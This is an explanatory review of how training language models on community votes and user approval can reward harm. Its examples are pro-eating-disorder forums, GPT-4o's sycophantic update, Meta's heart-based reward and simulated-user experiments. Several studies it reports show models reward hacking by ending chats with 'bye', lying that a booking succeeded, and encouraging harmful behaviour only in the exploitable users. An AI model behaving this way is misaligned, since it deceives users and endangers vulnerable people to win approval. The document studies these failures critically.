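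The example assumes that the developer uses the number of votes for each reply. *VPO* (2024) similarly converts the scores of both comments in an SHP pair into a target probability. Many methods use only which comment won, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a forum has many such threads, each with 20 votes, and each vote has a 75% chance of going to the harmful reply. The harmful reply will win in about 99% of the threads. A reward model trained only on the winners would learn that people almost always prefer harmful replies, even though readers were evenly split. With ties left out, the gap would be about 5.5 instead of 1.1, and with β = 0.5 the final model would give the harmful reply more than 99.9% of the time.

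Real training is unlikely to go that far, because a reward model has to fit many kinds of conversation at once and developers usually combine votes with other data. But some training methods also discard the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues used one that compares a group of answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by the spread of the rewards. If a group contains only two levels of reward, this cancels the size of the gap, so a narrow preference has the same effect as a strong one.

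### Herding, visibility and silence

Even if everyone voted at the same rate, the votes could mislead because people influence one another. Reddit scores are public, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely. The Stanford researchers cite a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues for this "herding effect", and Glenski and Weninger also found evidence of it when they cast random votes on Reddit posts. Herding breaks the assumption that votes are independent. Twenty people who each read both replies carefully provide more information than one careful reader followed by 19 people who partly copied earlier votes, but the vote count can be the same.

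Suppose two replies are equally good, but each new voter has a 60% chance of backing whichever is ahead. One reply will end up with about 60% of the votes, which produces a learned gap of ln 1.5 between the two. If that reply is the harmful one, the model from the earlier example would give it 20% of the time instead of 10%.

Over many threads, this kind of error would mostly cancel out if each kind of reply were equally likely to take the early lead, but not if early voters tended to favour the same kind. A forum's most active members probably see new replies first, so herding could amplify their preferences even if less active members later voted just as often.

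SHP's timing rule doesn't prevent herding, because a later comment can also benefit from a few lucky early votes. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that their labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently without seeing the score. They also say it is unclear whether herding changes people's preferences temporarily or permanently.

It is also wrong to assume that everyone who voted saw both replies and chose between them. A reply can get more votes because more people saw it, as with the YouTube videos. Reddit users can also upvote both replies, or upvote one without reading the other, so a difference in scores is not a count of direct choices.

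The timing rule only partly helps with this. A later reply has had less time to collect votes, but more people may have seen it if Reddit displayed it near the top. Reddit may also hide a comment with more downvotes than upvotes, depending on a user's settings, according to Pew Research Center. SHP leaves out comments with scores below 2, so a reward model trained on it learns to rank replies that people at least somewhat liked and is trained on very few that they rejected.

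Finally, a developer who treats the votes as the community's preference assumes that people who didn't vote would have split the same way as those who did. The 15-to-5 example shows what can happen when that is false. The votes leave out both readers who dislike a dangerous reply but say nothing and people who had already left the forum.

*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) examines missing votes in four online civic consultations, where over 90,000 participants cast a million votes, about 11 each. No participant could review every proposal, and the researchers warn that such sparse votes misrepresent how much people agree and how much support minorities have. Platforms increasingly use models to predict the missing votes. The researchers argue that these models should be judged on whether they preserve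 the overall pattern of opinion as well as on how many individual votes they predict correctly. In a forum where 80% of members prefer comforting replies, a model that always predicted a vote for comfort would be right about 80% of the members, but its predictions would show no support for replies that advise seeing a doctor, even though the other members wanted them.

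## What happens when a model learns from an eating disorder community?

The model can learn to write like a member. Two research teams have trained language models on text from eating disorder communities, and in both studies judges thought the trained models sounded more like the community than an ordinary model did. Neither team tested whether someone with an eating disorder could safely talk to these models.

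Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, taught models to imitate people's posts, regardless of how many likes each post had. Gerard and Volkova instead taught models to prefer the kinds of replies a community accepts. Only the second study involves preference learning, but the first shows how much a model can learn from posts alone.

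### Imitating six Twitter communities

Chu and colleagues started with 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users about eating disorders, dieting and body image. This appears to be the collection in which Lerman, who worked on both studies, found closed pro-anorexia groups. The researchers used a similar method, based on who retweeted whom, to sort users into six communities. One was pro-ED, and another, which they call "anti-ED", attacked the pro-ED community and urged others to avoid it. The other four discussed ketogenic diets, weight-loss drugs, body image and healthy living.

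The team kept up to 10,000 tweets from each community, choosing those whose wording another language model could predict best. The anti-ED community supplied only 2,900. They then trained a separate copy of Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, for each community. Each example paired a request to write a tweet with a real tweet as the answer. They also added 52,000 general examples so that the models would still follow other instructions. Tweets therefore made up at most 16% of the training data. Training each model took about three hours on four powerful chips.

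Approval played almost no part in the training. Retweets helped determine who belonged to each community, but after that every tweet counted equally, regardless of how many people liked or shared it. The researchers also left out replies, so the training data didn't show how members respond to someone who says she is getting worse.

The team tested the tuned models by asking them for tweets on 27 topics related to eating disorders, and discarded any that closely copied a real one. For comparison, they showed an untuned Llama-3 model 250 of a community's tweets and asked it to write as a member. An annotator who knew eating disorder communities on social media then compared 300 pairs of tweets, one from each model, with 50 pairs for each community. The annotator thought the tuned model's tweet fitted the community better in 248 pairs (83%).

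That is a large margin, though it depends on one person's judgement. Since both tweets in each pair came from a model, the result shows that training worked better than giving examples, but not that a reader would mistake the tuned model for a member. The annotator considered insider language, recurring themes, capitalisation and coherence, but not whether a tweet might hurt someone.

The tuned models also did better on most of the automatic tests. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which community a tweet came from, and it was right 74% of the time on real tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 on tweets from the tuned models and 0.40 on tweets from the untuned one. The tuned models' tweets were also closer in meaning to the real ones for five of the six communities. For the weight-loss drug community, tuning more than doubled the distance from the real tweets.

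A further test examined harm, which Chu and colleagues define as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting and the objectification of bodies. Two eating disorder experts labelled 360 tweets, a third of them real, a third from the tuned models and a third from the untuned one. A model did well on this test if it was harmful in the same ways as the community. The researchers concluded that the tuned models reproduced a community's mix of harmful content more accurately than the untuned one.

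The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The experts agreed on a type of harm for only 41 tweets, or about five on average for each combination of three sources and three types. They also often disagreed about whether a tweet was harmful at all. Their agreement score was 0.453, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Giving the models a screening questionnaire

The researchers then gave the tuned models questions from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, a questionnaire designed for people. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Five of the questions produce a score from 0 to 100 for concern about weight and shape. For three further criteria, a yes indicates a higher risk. The table gives the published results.

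| Community | Concern score | Weight is very important | Afraid of gaining weight | Several unhealthy ways of controlling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-ED | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ketogenic diets | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight-loss drugs | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body image | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy living | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-ED | 13.3 | No | No | No |

The pro-ED model had the highest score and met all three other criteria, while the anti-ED model tied for the lowest score and met none of the criteria. These results fit what the communities post. The high result for ketogenic diets also fits the researchers' concern that strict dieting can lead to an eating disorder.

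However, the answers in the paper's appendix don't fully match the table. The anti-ED model's most common answer was that it was moderately afraid of gaining a small amount of weight. That meets the second of the three criteria by the study's definition, and the pro-ED model gave the same answer. The "No" in the table is probably a mistake, because this answer accounts for 10 of the 13.3 points in the anti-ED model's concern score.

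The last column has a similar problem. The models for ketogenic diets, body image and healthy living have the same published answers to the questions about controlling weight, yet only the ketogenic diet model is counted as meeting the criterion. But recalculating the six concern scores from the published answers gives the same numbers.

Even the pro-ED model's score comes mostly from moderate answers. On one question, its most frequent answer was that it worried slightly less about weight and shape than other people. Chu and colleagues don't give a cut-off for a high score or report how an untuned Llama-3 answers the questions. The table therefore shows how the tuned models differ from each other, but not how much training changed any of them.

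It is also unclear what the answers show about people, because a model has no body weight and picks the option that best fits the text it learned from. Nobody gave the questionnaire to the community's members, so it is unknown whether they would answer the same way. The researchers thought that screening members directly would be impractical and perhaps unethical.

They hope that moderators could use such models to find communities at risk. They also warn that labelling a whole community could misdiagnose some of its members and lead to unfair bans. They say they will share their code only with researchers who have a legitimate purpose, because someone could use the method to produce harmful posts.

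### How DGRO learns from accepted replies

Gerard and Volkova introduced density-guided response optimization (DGRO) in March 2026 for communities where nobody has labelled which replies are better. It is based on the idea that the replies a community accepts in similar situations tend to resemble one another, while rejected replies are more scattered. Acceptance density measures how close a reply is to those accepted replies.

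The method works as follows:

1. An encoder, a model that represents text as numbers, converts past posts and replies into points on a map of meaning. Texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a given post, DGRO finds the 150 past contexts that are nearest to it on the map.
3. It estimates how densely the replies from those contexts surround each candidate reply.
4. It labels the candidate in the denser area as preferred and the other as rejected.
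5. After forming many such pairs, it trains a language model on them with DPO.

Suppose a member writes that she is getting worse, and that in the 150 most similar contexts, 120 replies offered comfort and 30 advised treatment. If the two groups are equally tightly clustered, a typical comforting reply has four times the density of a typical reply advising treatment, so DGRO labels the comforting reply as preferred. It would give the same label if the split were 80 to 70, because each pair records only which reply was preferred.

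Density also depends on how similar the replies are. Thirty nearly identical replies can form a denser cluster than 120 varied ones, so a stock phrase could outrank a more common sentiment that people express in many ways.

Gerard and Volkova first tested density on seven forums from SHP, the collection of Reddit comments labeled by votes. They pooled the preferred and rejected comments without their labels, then checked how often voters had preferred the denser comment in a new pair. Density in this test measured how typical a comment was of its forum, but it still partly reflected approval because SHP leaves out comments with scores below 2.

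| Forum | Acceptance density | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 64% | 72% |

Guessing would be right half the time. On average, density achieved nearly two thirds of the trained model's improvement over guessing, without using any vote labels. Accuracy fell in every forum when the researchers compared comments with random ones from the whole forum instead of ones from similar contexts. So the method depends on what people say in a particular situation.

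Density was also more accurate where voters agreed more strongly, and this pattern was statistically clear in four of the seven forums. If it holds elsewhere, DGRO would learn a harmful preference most reliably in a forum where nearly everyone shares it. It might not need much data either, since it reached 95% of its best accuracy in the seven test forums with 50 to 1,450 pairs.

The researchers then used density to create training pairs for Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight language model. Training on these pairs produced a large fraction of the agreement with voters' preferences that training on the real vote labels did. Four other models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results, though all five are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

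### Applying it to eating disorder communities

For their main application, Gerard and Volkova collected about 9.2 million posts from Reddit, 1.6 million from specialised forums and 43,000 from Twitter. They list as signs of acceptance upvotes and the depth of comment threads on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, and replies and the continuation of a thread on the forums. Several of these measure engagement more than approval, so a long argument about a dangerous reply could look like acceptance of it.

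Gerard and Volkova call these "eating disorder support" communities and say that clinicians helped them prepare the data. Their description of the data and their appendices don't name the communities or explain how they chose them, so it is hard to tell how many were pro-ED. The word "support" doesn't rule out a pro-ED community, since Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, describe one website both as a support forum and as a pro-anorexia community. At least some of Gerard and Volkova's data seems far from pro-ED. In one printed exchange, someone who appears to be a doctor warns about the safety of a weight-loss drug from unofficial suppliers.

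The researchers compared DGRO with three alternatives: an ordinary instruction-following model, a model given examples from the community in its prompt, and a model trained to imitate the community's text, much as Chu and colleagues had done. Three commercial language models each judged every comparison three times. They assessed whether a reply was relevant to the post and whether it was authentic, meaning it matched the community's usual tone and way of talking. The table shows how often DGRO won.

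| Source | Against the ordinary model | Against examples in the prompt | Against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Specialised forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |

DGRO won most of the comparisons in every case, but its lead over imitation was small. For Reddit, the size of that lead is uncertain because the paper gives two different win rates. The results table has 53.8%, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, while the main text has 58.8% and a p-value below 0.001. That p-value fits 58.8% better, since 53.8% with the stated margin would give a p-value of about 0.02. Both figures favour DGRO, though 53.8% is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

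Imitation may therefore account for most of the improvement. If these judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, the Reddit figures imply that imitation alone would beat the ordinary model about 72% of the time, or 68% if the figure in the main text is right. A developer who used no votes could still end up with a model that sounded very much like a community member.

Three experts for each community assessed 50 examples to check the language models' judgements. In the eating disorder communities, the models' judgements matched those of the expert majority in 75% to 79% of cases. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, which is unsurprising when judging whether something sounds authentic.

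In the printed example that shows the method at its best, a member is afraid of losing control of her eating. The DGRO model's reply acknowledges her progress and suggests she pause and consider what she needs, while the imitation model's reply rambles and repeats itself. The researchers picked this example to illustrate differences in style, so it is weak evidence of how often DGRO's replies would be helpful.

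DGRO failed in the exchange about the weight-loss drug. It had to rank two generated candidates, and neither resembled anything members had said in similar contexts. It ranked an irrelevant description of a popular diet's supposed health benefits higher. Gerard and Volkova call such rankings "effectively arbitrary". In an eating disorder community, an arbitrary choice can still favour diet advice, and DPO would treat it like any other preference.

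Sounding like a community in general is also easier than predicting how it would respond to a particular post. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) asked two of Google's Gemini models to write comments on news stories as members of 207 Reddit forums. Telling the models which forum they were writing for helped them match its overall attitudes. But for individual stories, they got the attitude right between 59% and 63% of the time, whether or not they knew the forum. The study prompted the models instead of training them, and the stories were about COVID-19, so models trained on a single forum may do better. Still, the average tone of a model's replies is a poor guide to what it will tell a particular person.

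### The case for learning from the community itself

Gerard and Volkova's strongest argument is that outside judges can misunderstand a community. One person Feuston and colleagues interviewed felt that being sent a helpline number was like being told to go away, but someone who has never visited an eating disorder forum might choose a polite paragraph with a helpline number as the best reply. Earlier research that Gerard and Volkova cite found that ordinary models often produce replies that community members consider inauthentic or harmful.

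Outsiders can also misread hostility. A rater who valued politeness above all might mark down the strongest critics of pro-anorexia content, much like the software that flagged such critics as abusive.

Labelling can also hurt the people who do it. Choosing between replies means reading one distressing post after another, which may bring back painful experiences for members with eating disorders. DGRO avoids this by using existing conversations, although the members who wrote them for one another never agreed to have them used to train a model.

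These are good reasons to learn how a community talks, but they don't show that what it accepts is good for its members. Gerard and Volkova also still relied partly on outside judgement, using experts and commercial language models to decide what sounded authentic.

They acknowledge that DGRO "reproduces patterns present in community acceptance data, including harmful norms or misinformation". Nothing in the training corrects those norms, so developers would have to add filters or other safeguards. They also warn that a coordinated group could manipulate the result. They recommend consulting the people affected before anyone uses the method in a mental health forum.

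They also say that explicit human supervision remains necessary in communities that are small, polarised, changing quickly or governed by harmful norms. A pro-ED community has harmful norms by definition. So in the communities where DGRO would be most dangerous, its creators' own standard still requires the human judgements that developers hoped to do without.

Not every developer will be this cautious, and the tools are becoming easier to use. *RedditPersona* (2026) provides a reusable framework for turning newly collected Reddit forums into training data and adapted models. *KARMA* (2026) takes a more direct approach than DGRO by training a reward model on about 360,000 examples to predict whether Reddit users will reward a reply. Its experiments took only 20 hours of computing time on A100 chips. Someone could apply similar methods to an eating disorder forum without consulting a clinician,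 though neither project is about eating disorders.

### Why an authentic reply may not be safe

Together, the studies by Chu and colleagues and by Gerard and Volkova show that a model can reproduce a community's way of talking fairly well, but this fidelity doesn't indicate whether the replies are safe. The comforting reply to the member whose family wants her to see a doctor is relevant because it answers her post, and authentic because it sounds like the forum. It could get full marks from Gerard and Volkova's judges while giving her a reason to put off treatment.

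Neither their evaluation nor the appendices include a separate measure of harm, so we can't tell from DGRO's 76.1% win rate over the ordinary model on Twitter whether its replies are safer, more dangerous or about the same.

The ordinary model might not have been safe either. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on requests about food and eating, and a clinician reviewed 268 of the replies. Up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% when a request involved more risk, for example because the user mentioned an eating disorder or asked for a very restrictive diet. These models had no special training on an eating disorder community. To find out whether such training makes a model more dangerous, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after it.

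The closest evidence on how fidelity and safety can diverge comes from forums for people recovering from opioid addiction. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) identified these forums' norms from written rules, earlier research and votes, comparing a high-scoring reply with a low-scoring one for each of 50 posts. They had GPT-4 answer people's requests for support and used another language model to check whether the answers followed the norms. Experts separately checked a sample of 50 answers for risks.

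About 75% of GPT-4's answers followed the norm of validating the person asking for help. Sometimes this was dangerous. When one person wanted to stop taking medication for opioid addiction, GPT-4 affirmed the wish without mentioning the risks. The experts thought it should have gently asked about the person's reasons. A human member could make the same mistake, but a model that learns to validate people because voters like it could repeat the mistake in thousands of conversations.

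Another norm was to share personal experience, which a model has to make up. About 30% of the answers included made-up experience, and some claimed that the writer had been through treatment. A model trained to sound like a member of an eating disorder forum could do the same, since members often write about their own illness. A reader who believed she was talking to someone with the same illness might trust the model's advice more than she should.

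Following a community's norms can also make answers safer. The opioid forums discouraged people from prescribing treatment to one another, but about 35% of GPT-4's answers broke that norm, some by recommending specific doses. A single forum can have both protective and dangerous norms, so an overall score for how closely a model follows them can hide which ones it has learned.

Wang, Chu and colleagues measured safety separately. Two of them, Chu and Lerman, also worked on the Twitter study. They gave 97 questions from the eating disorder forum to three recent open-weight models, without first training them on any community. Anthropic's Claude graded the answers for seven kinds of harm, including encouraging disordered behaviour and helping someone hide symptoms. It graded each answer by its likely effect on a vulnerable person, regardless of tone or apparent intention, so a warm, authentic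 answer could receive the worst grade. A disclaimer did not excuse bad advice.

The models gave high-risk answers about twice as often when they received only the question as when they also received a short description of the user. Descriptions that openly mentioned an eating disorder raised the average safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models evidently missed some of the warning signs in the questions, which often used the community's language. This is one reason to train on community data, because a model that has learned how members talk may be better at detecting when someone is in danger. Developers could train a model to recognise risk from that language without training it to answer as a member would.

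A clinician independently made 628 of the same judgements as Claude and agreed with it on 74% of them. Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%. Adding a question about harm to an evaluation like Gerard and Volkova's would help, but if the language models judging the replies also underrated the risk, the trained model would look safer than it was.

No published study appears to have repeated either community experiment with a clinical measure of harm. A direct test would give the same posts to an ordinary model, an imitation model and a DGRO model, and have clinicians rate the danger of each reply without knowing which model wrote it. Members or other experts would rate authenticity separately. If DGRO's replies were both more authentic and safer than the others, acceptance would have been a useful guide in that community. If they were more authentic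 but more dangerous, comparing them with the imitation model's replies would show how much harm learning what the community accepts had added.

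## Does training on ordinary users' approval fail in the same way?

Ordinary users' approval can also reward harmful answers, but often for different reasons. In a pro-ED forum, most voters may prefer replies that are bad for them. Most users of a general chatbot probably don't, but many like to hear that they are right, and a few may reward answers that make them worse off. The best-known failure happened in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

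### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people or agreed with them when it should have questioned what they said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

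OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had limited sycophancy.

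A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. If it counts for only 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70, although the individual scores haven't changed.

It isn't clear how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. The update also changed how ChatGPT used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison of the update with and without the clicks.

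Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of people in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to different versions, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

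Neither this account nor the company's shorter first statement mentions eating disorders, so it is unknown whether the update encouraged anyone's illness.

### Do people prefer flattering answers?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge who was wrong. Participants took the role of a person whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

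People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, sycophantic replies raised people's sense of being in the right by 43% to 62% and lowered their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. After the live chat, they were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the critical one.

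A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to make amends. However, the experiments measured only what people intended to do after a single exchange, not what they later did. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, so some participants may have disliked criticism more than they liked flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took replies meant to be neutral as agreement.

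Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from the same forum in which Reddit users had found the poster at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Reddit voters were judging strangers' conflicts and had little reason to want the poster to be right. Voters in a pro-ED forum may have the same illness as the person they are answering and want reassurance about it themselves, which would make them less independent.

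In the data that developers use for preference learning, people favor agreement less strongly and less consistently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. It used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less validating one.

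| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining that they had asked the question | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, ties were the most common result, and people often preferred validation when the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's users preferred it especially strongly when someone made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Their preference for validation rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while the HH-RLHF workers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9. This could mean that people judge less carefully when the question is their own. But the conversations and instructions also differed between the collections, so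 the comparison can't isolate the effect of who was rating.

Ratings from a live chatbot show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people left moral judgements and important personal decisions to it. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers assessed the risk from the text and in most cases could not tell whether anyone came to harm.

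In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, only about 1 in 1,300 had a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality. If users gave a thumbs-up to 5% of ordinary conversations and 10% of the severe-risk ones, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise from 5% to about 5.004%, too small a change to notice.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has tested a reward based on the hearts that users can add to messages from its chatbot, Meta AI (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

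The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, giving helpfulness and safety the same weight in each but varying the weight given to predicted hearts. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
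|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A separate reward model produced the helpfulness scores. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. According to the paper's introduction, training increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the paper's results are less favourable.

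The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. People often gave a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the greatest weight on hearts began to end conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Someone who has just admitted she is getting worse may need a follow-up question much more than a goodbye.

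The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a heart to an answer that turns them down. Removing some of the unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The 28% increase means that users gave hearts to about 1.28 messages in every thousand instead of one. The experiment provides little evidence of what people thought of the other messages. The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many, and allowing for this would probably widen the interval. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the changes were good for users' health or relationships.

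### When only a few users reward harm

Training on approval can also produce a model that treats some people worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. The researchers started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings.

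They created four kinds of conversation and at first made all the simulated users easy to exploit:

- People told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. The model learned to encourage them.
- People tried to book something with a tool that failed. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of it.
- People were undecided about a risky action. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made them more likely to go ahead.
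- People asked about politics. The model learned to agree strongly with whatever views they seemed to hold, however extreme.

The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that most users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, it learned to encourage that behavior in those users while giving the others appropriate answers.

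Even a small minority of users can matter. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and the other 20 give one only to harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, while one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of gets all 1,000, so training for approval favours that model.

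The model could distinguish easily exploited users from others because it had information about each user. The descriptions of the easily exploited users included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without these hints. Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

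Common safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying and led it to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to exploit 2% of users.

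All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The researchers also concede that the conversations about risky actions were unrealistic. The results therefore show what training can do if some people reward harm and the model can recognise them, but not how many such people exist. A person with an eating disorder who hopes to hear that she can put off treatment might sometimes reward a model for saying so, and her messages could contain many clues that she would.

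### Competing for an audience

The audience's approval can also reward messages that mislead people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. For each task, another language model simulated an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages. The researchers trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In the version below, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Another language model checked the messages for problems.

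| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

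Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on a task where Llama's rate fell.

The additional training itself, rather than the pursuit of approval, may explain some of the increases. With a simpler training method that did not use the audience's reasons, Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although its pitches won barely more often than before.

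El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This shows that appeal learned from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. It does not show how people would have felt if they had learned that a description was false.

### How much of the problem comes from approval?

Models can be sycophantic before anyone trains them on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and after that learned from preferred and rejected answers. On three tests of sycophancy, their scores before the preference stage were at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons,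 by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

Earlier evidence was mixed on whether sycophancy comes from preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of HH-RLHF in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a study that found sycophancy in models with no preference training, and another that did not find it in OpenAI models without such training.

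These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because Yang and colleagues studied models trained on prepared sets of preferences, while OpenAI added a signal from its own users to a model already in use. But the findings suggest that a developer could discard every thumbs-up and still have a sycophantic model.

Giving a model information about the user can make it more sycophantic without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before a question, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI has also seen ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens generally.

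### Forum votes and chatbot feedback compared

Forum votes and chatbot feedback differ in who reacts to an answer and in what a developer can see.

| Source of approval | Who gives it | Who may be harmed | Would an average reveal harm to a minority? | Can the model change the raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in a pro-ED forum | Mostly members reading someone else's conversation | The person asking, other readers and the voters themselves | Often not, though harmful replies may also be the majority's favourites | Not if the votes come from an archive |
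| Thumbs and hearts in a chatbot | Usually the person who asked | Mainly that person, but also people they deal with | Probably not if the minority is small | Yes, over repeated conversations |
| Simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study | The user in the conversation | That user | No, when 2% were easy to exploit | Yes, in the conversations about risky actions |
| Simulated audiences in El and Zou's study | Customers, voters and social media users | The audience and people outside it | No, because training used the majority's choice | Not during training, since each choice was separate |

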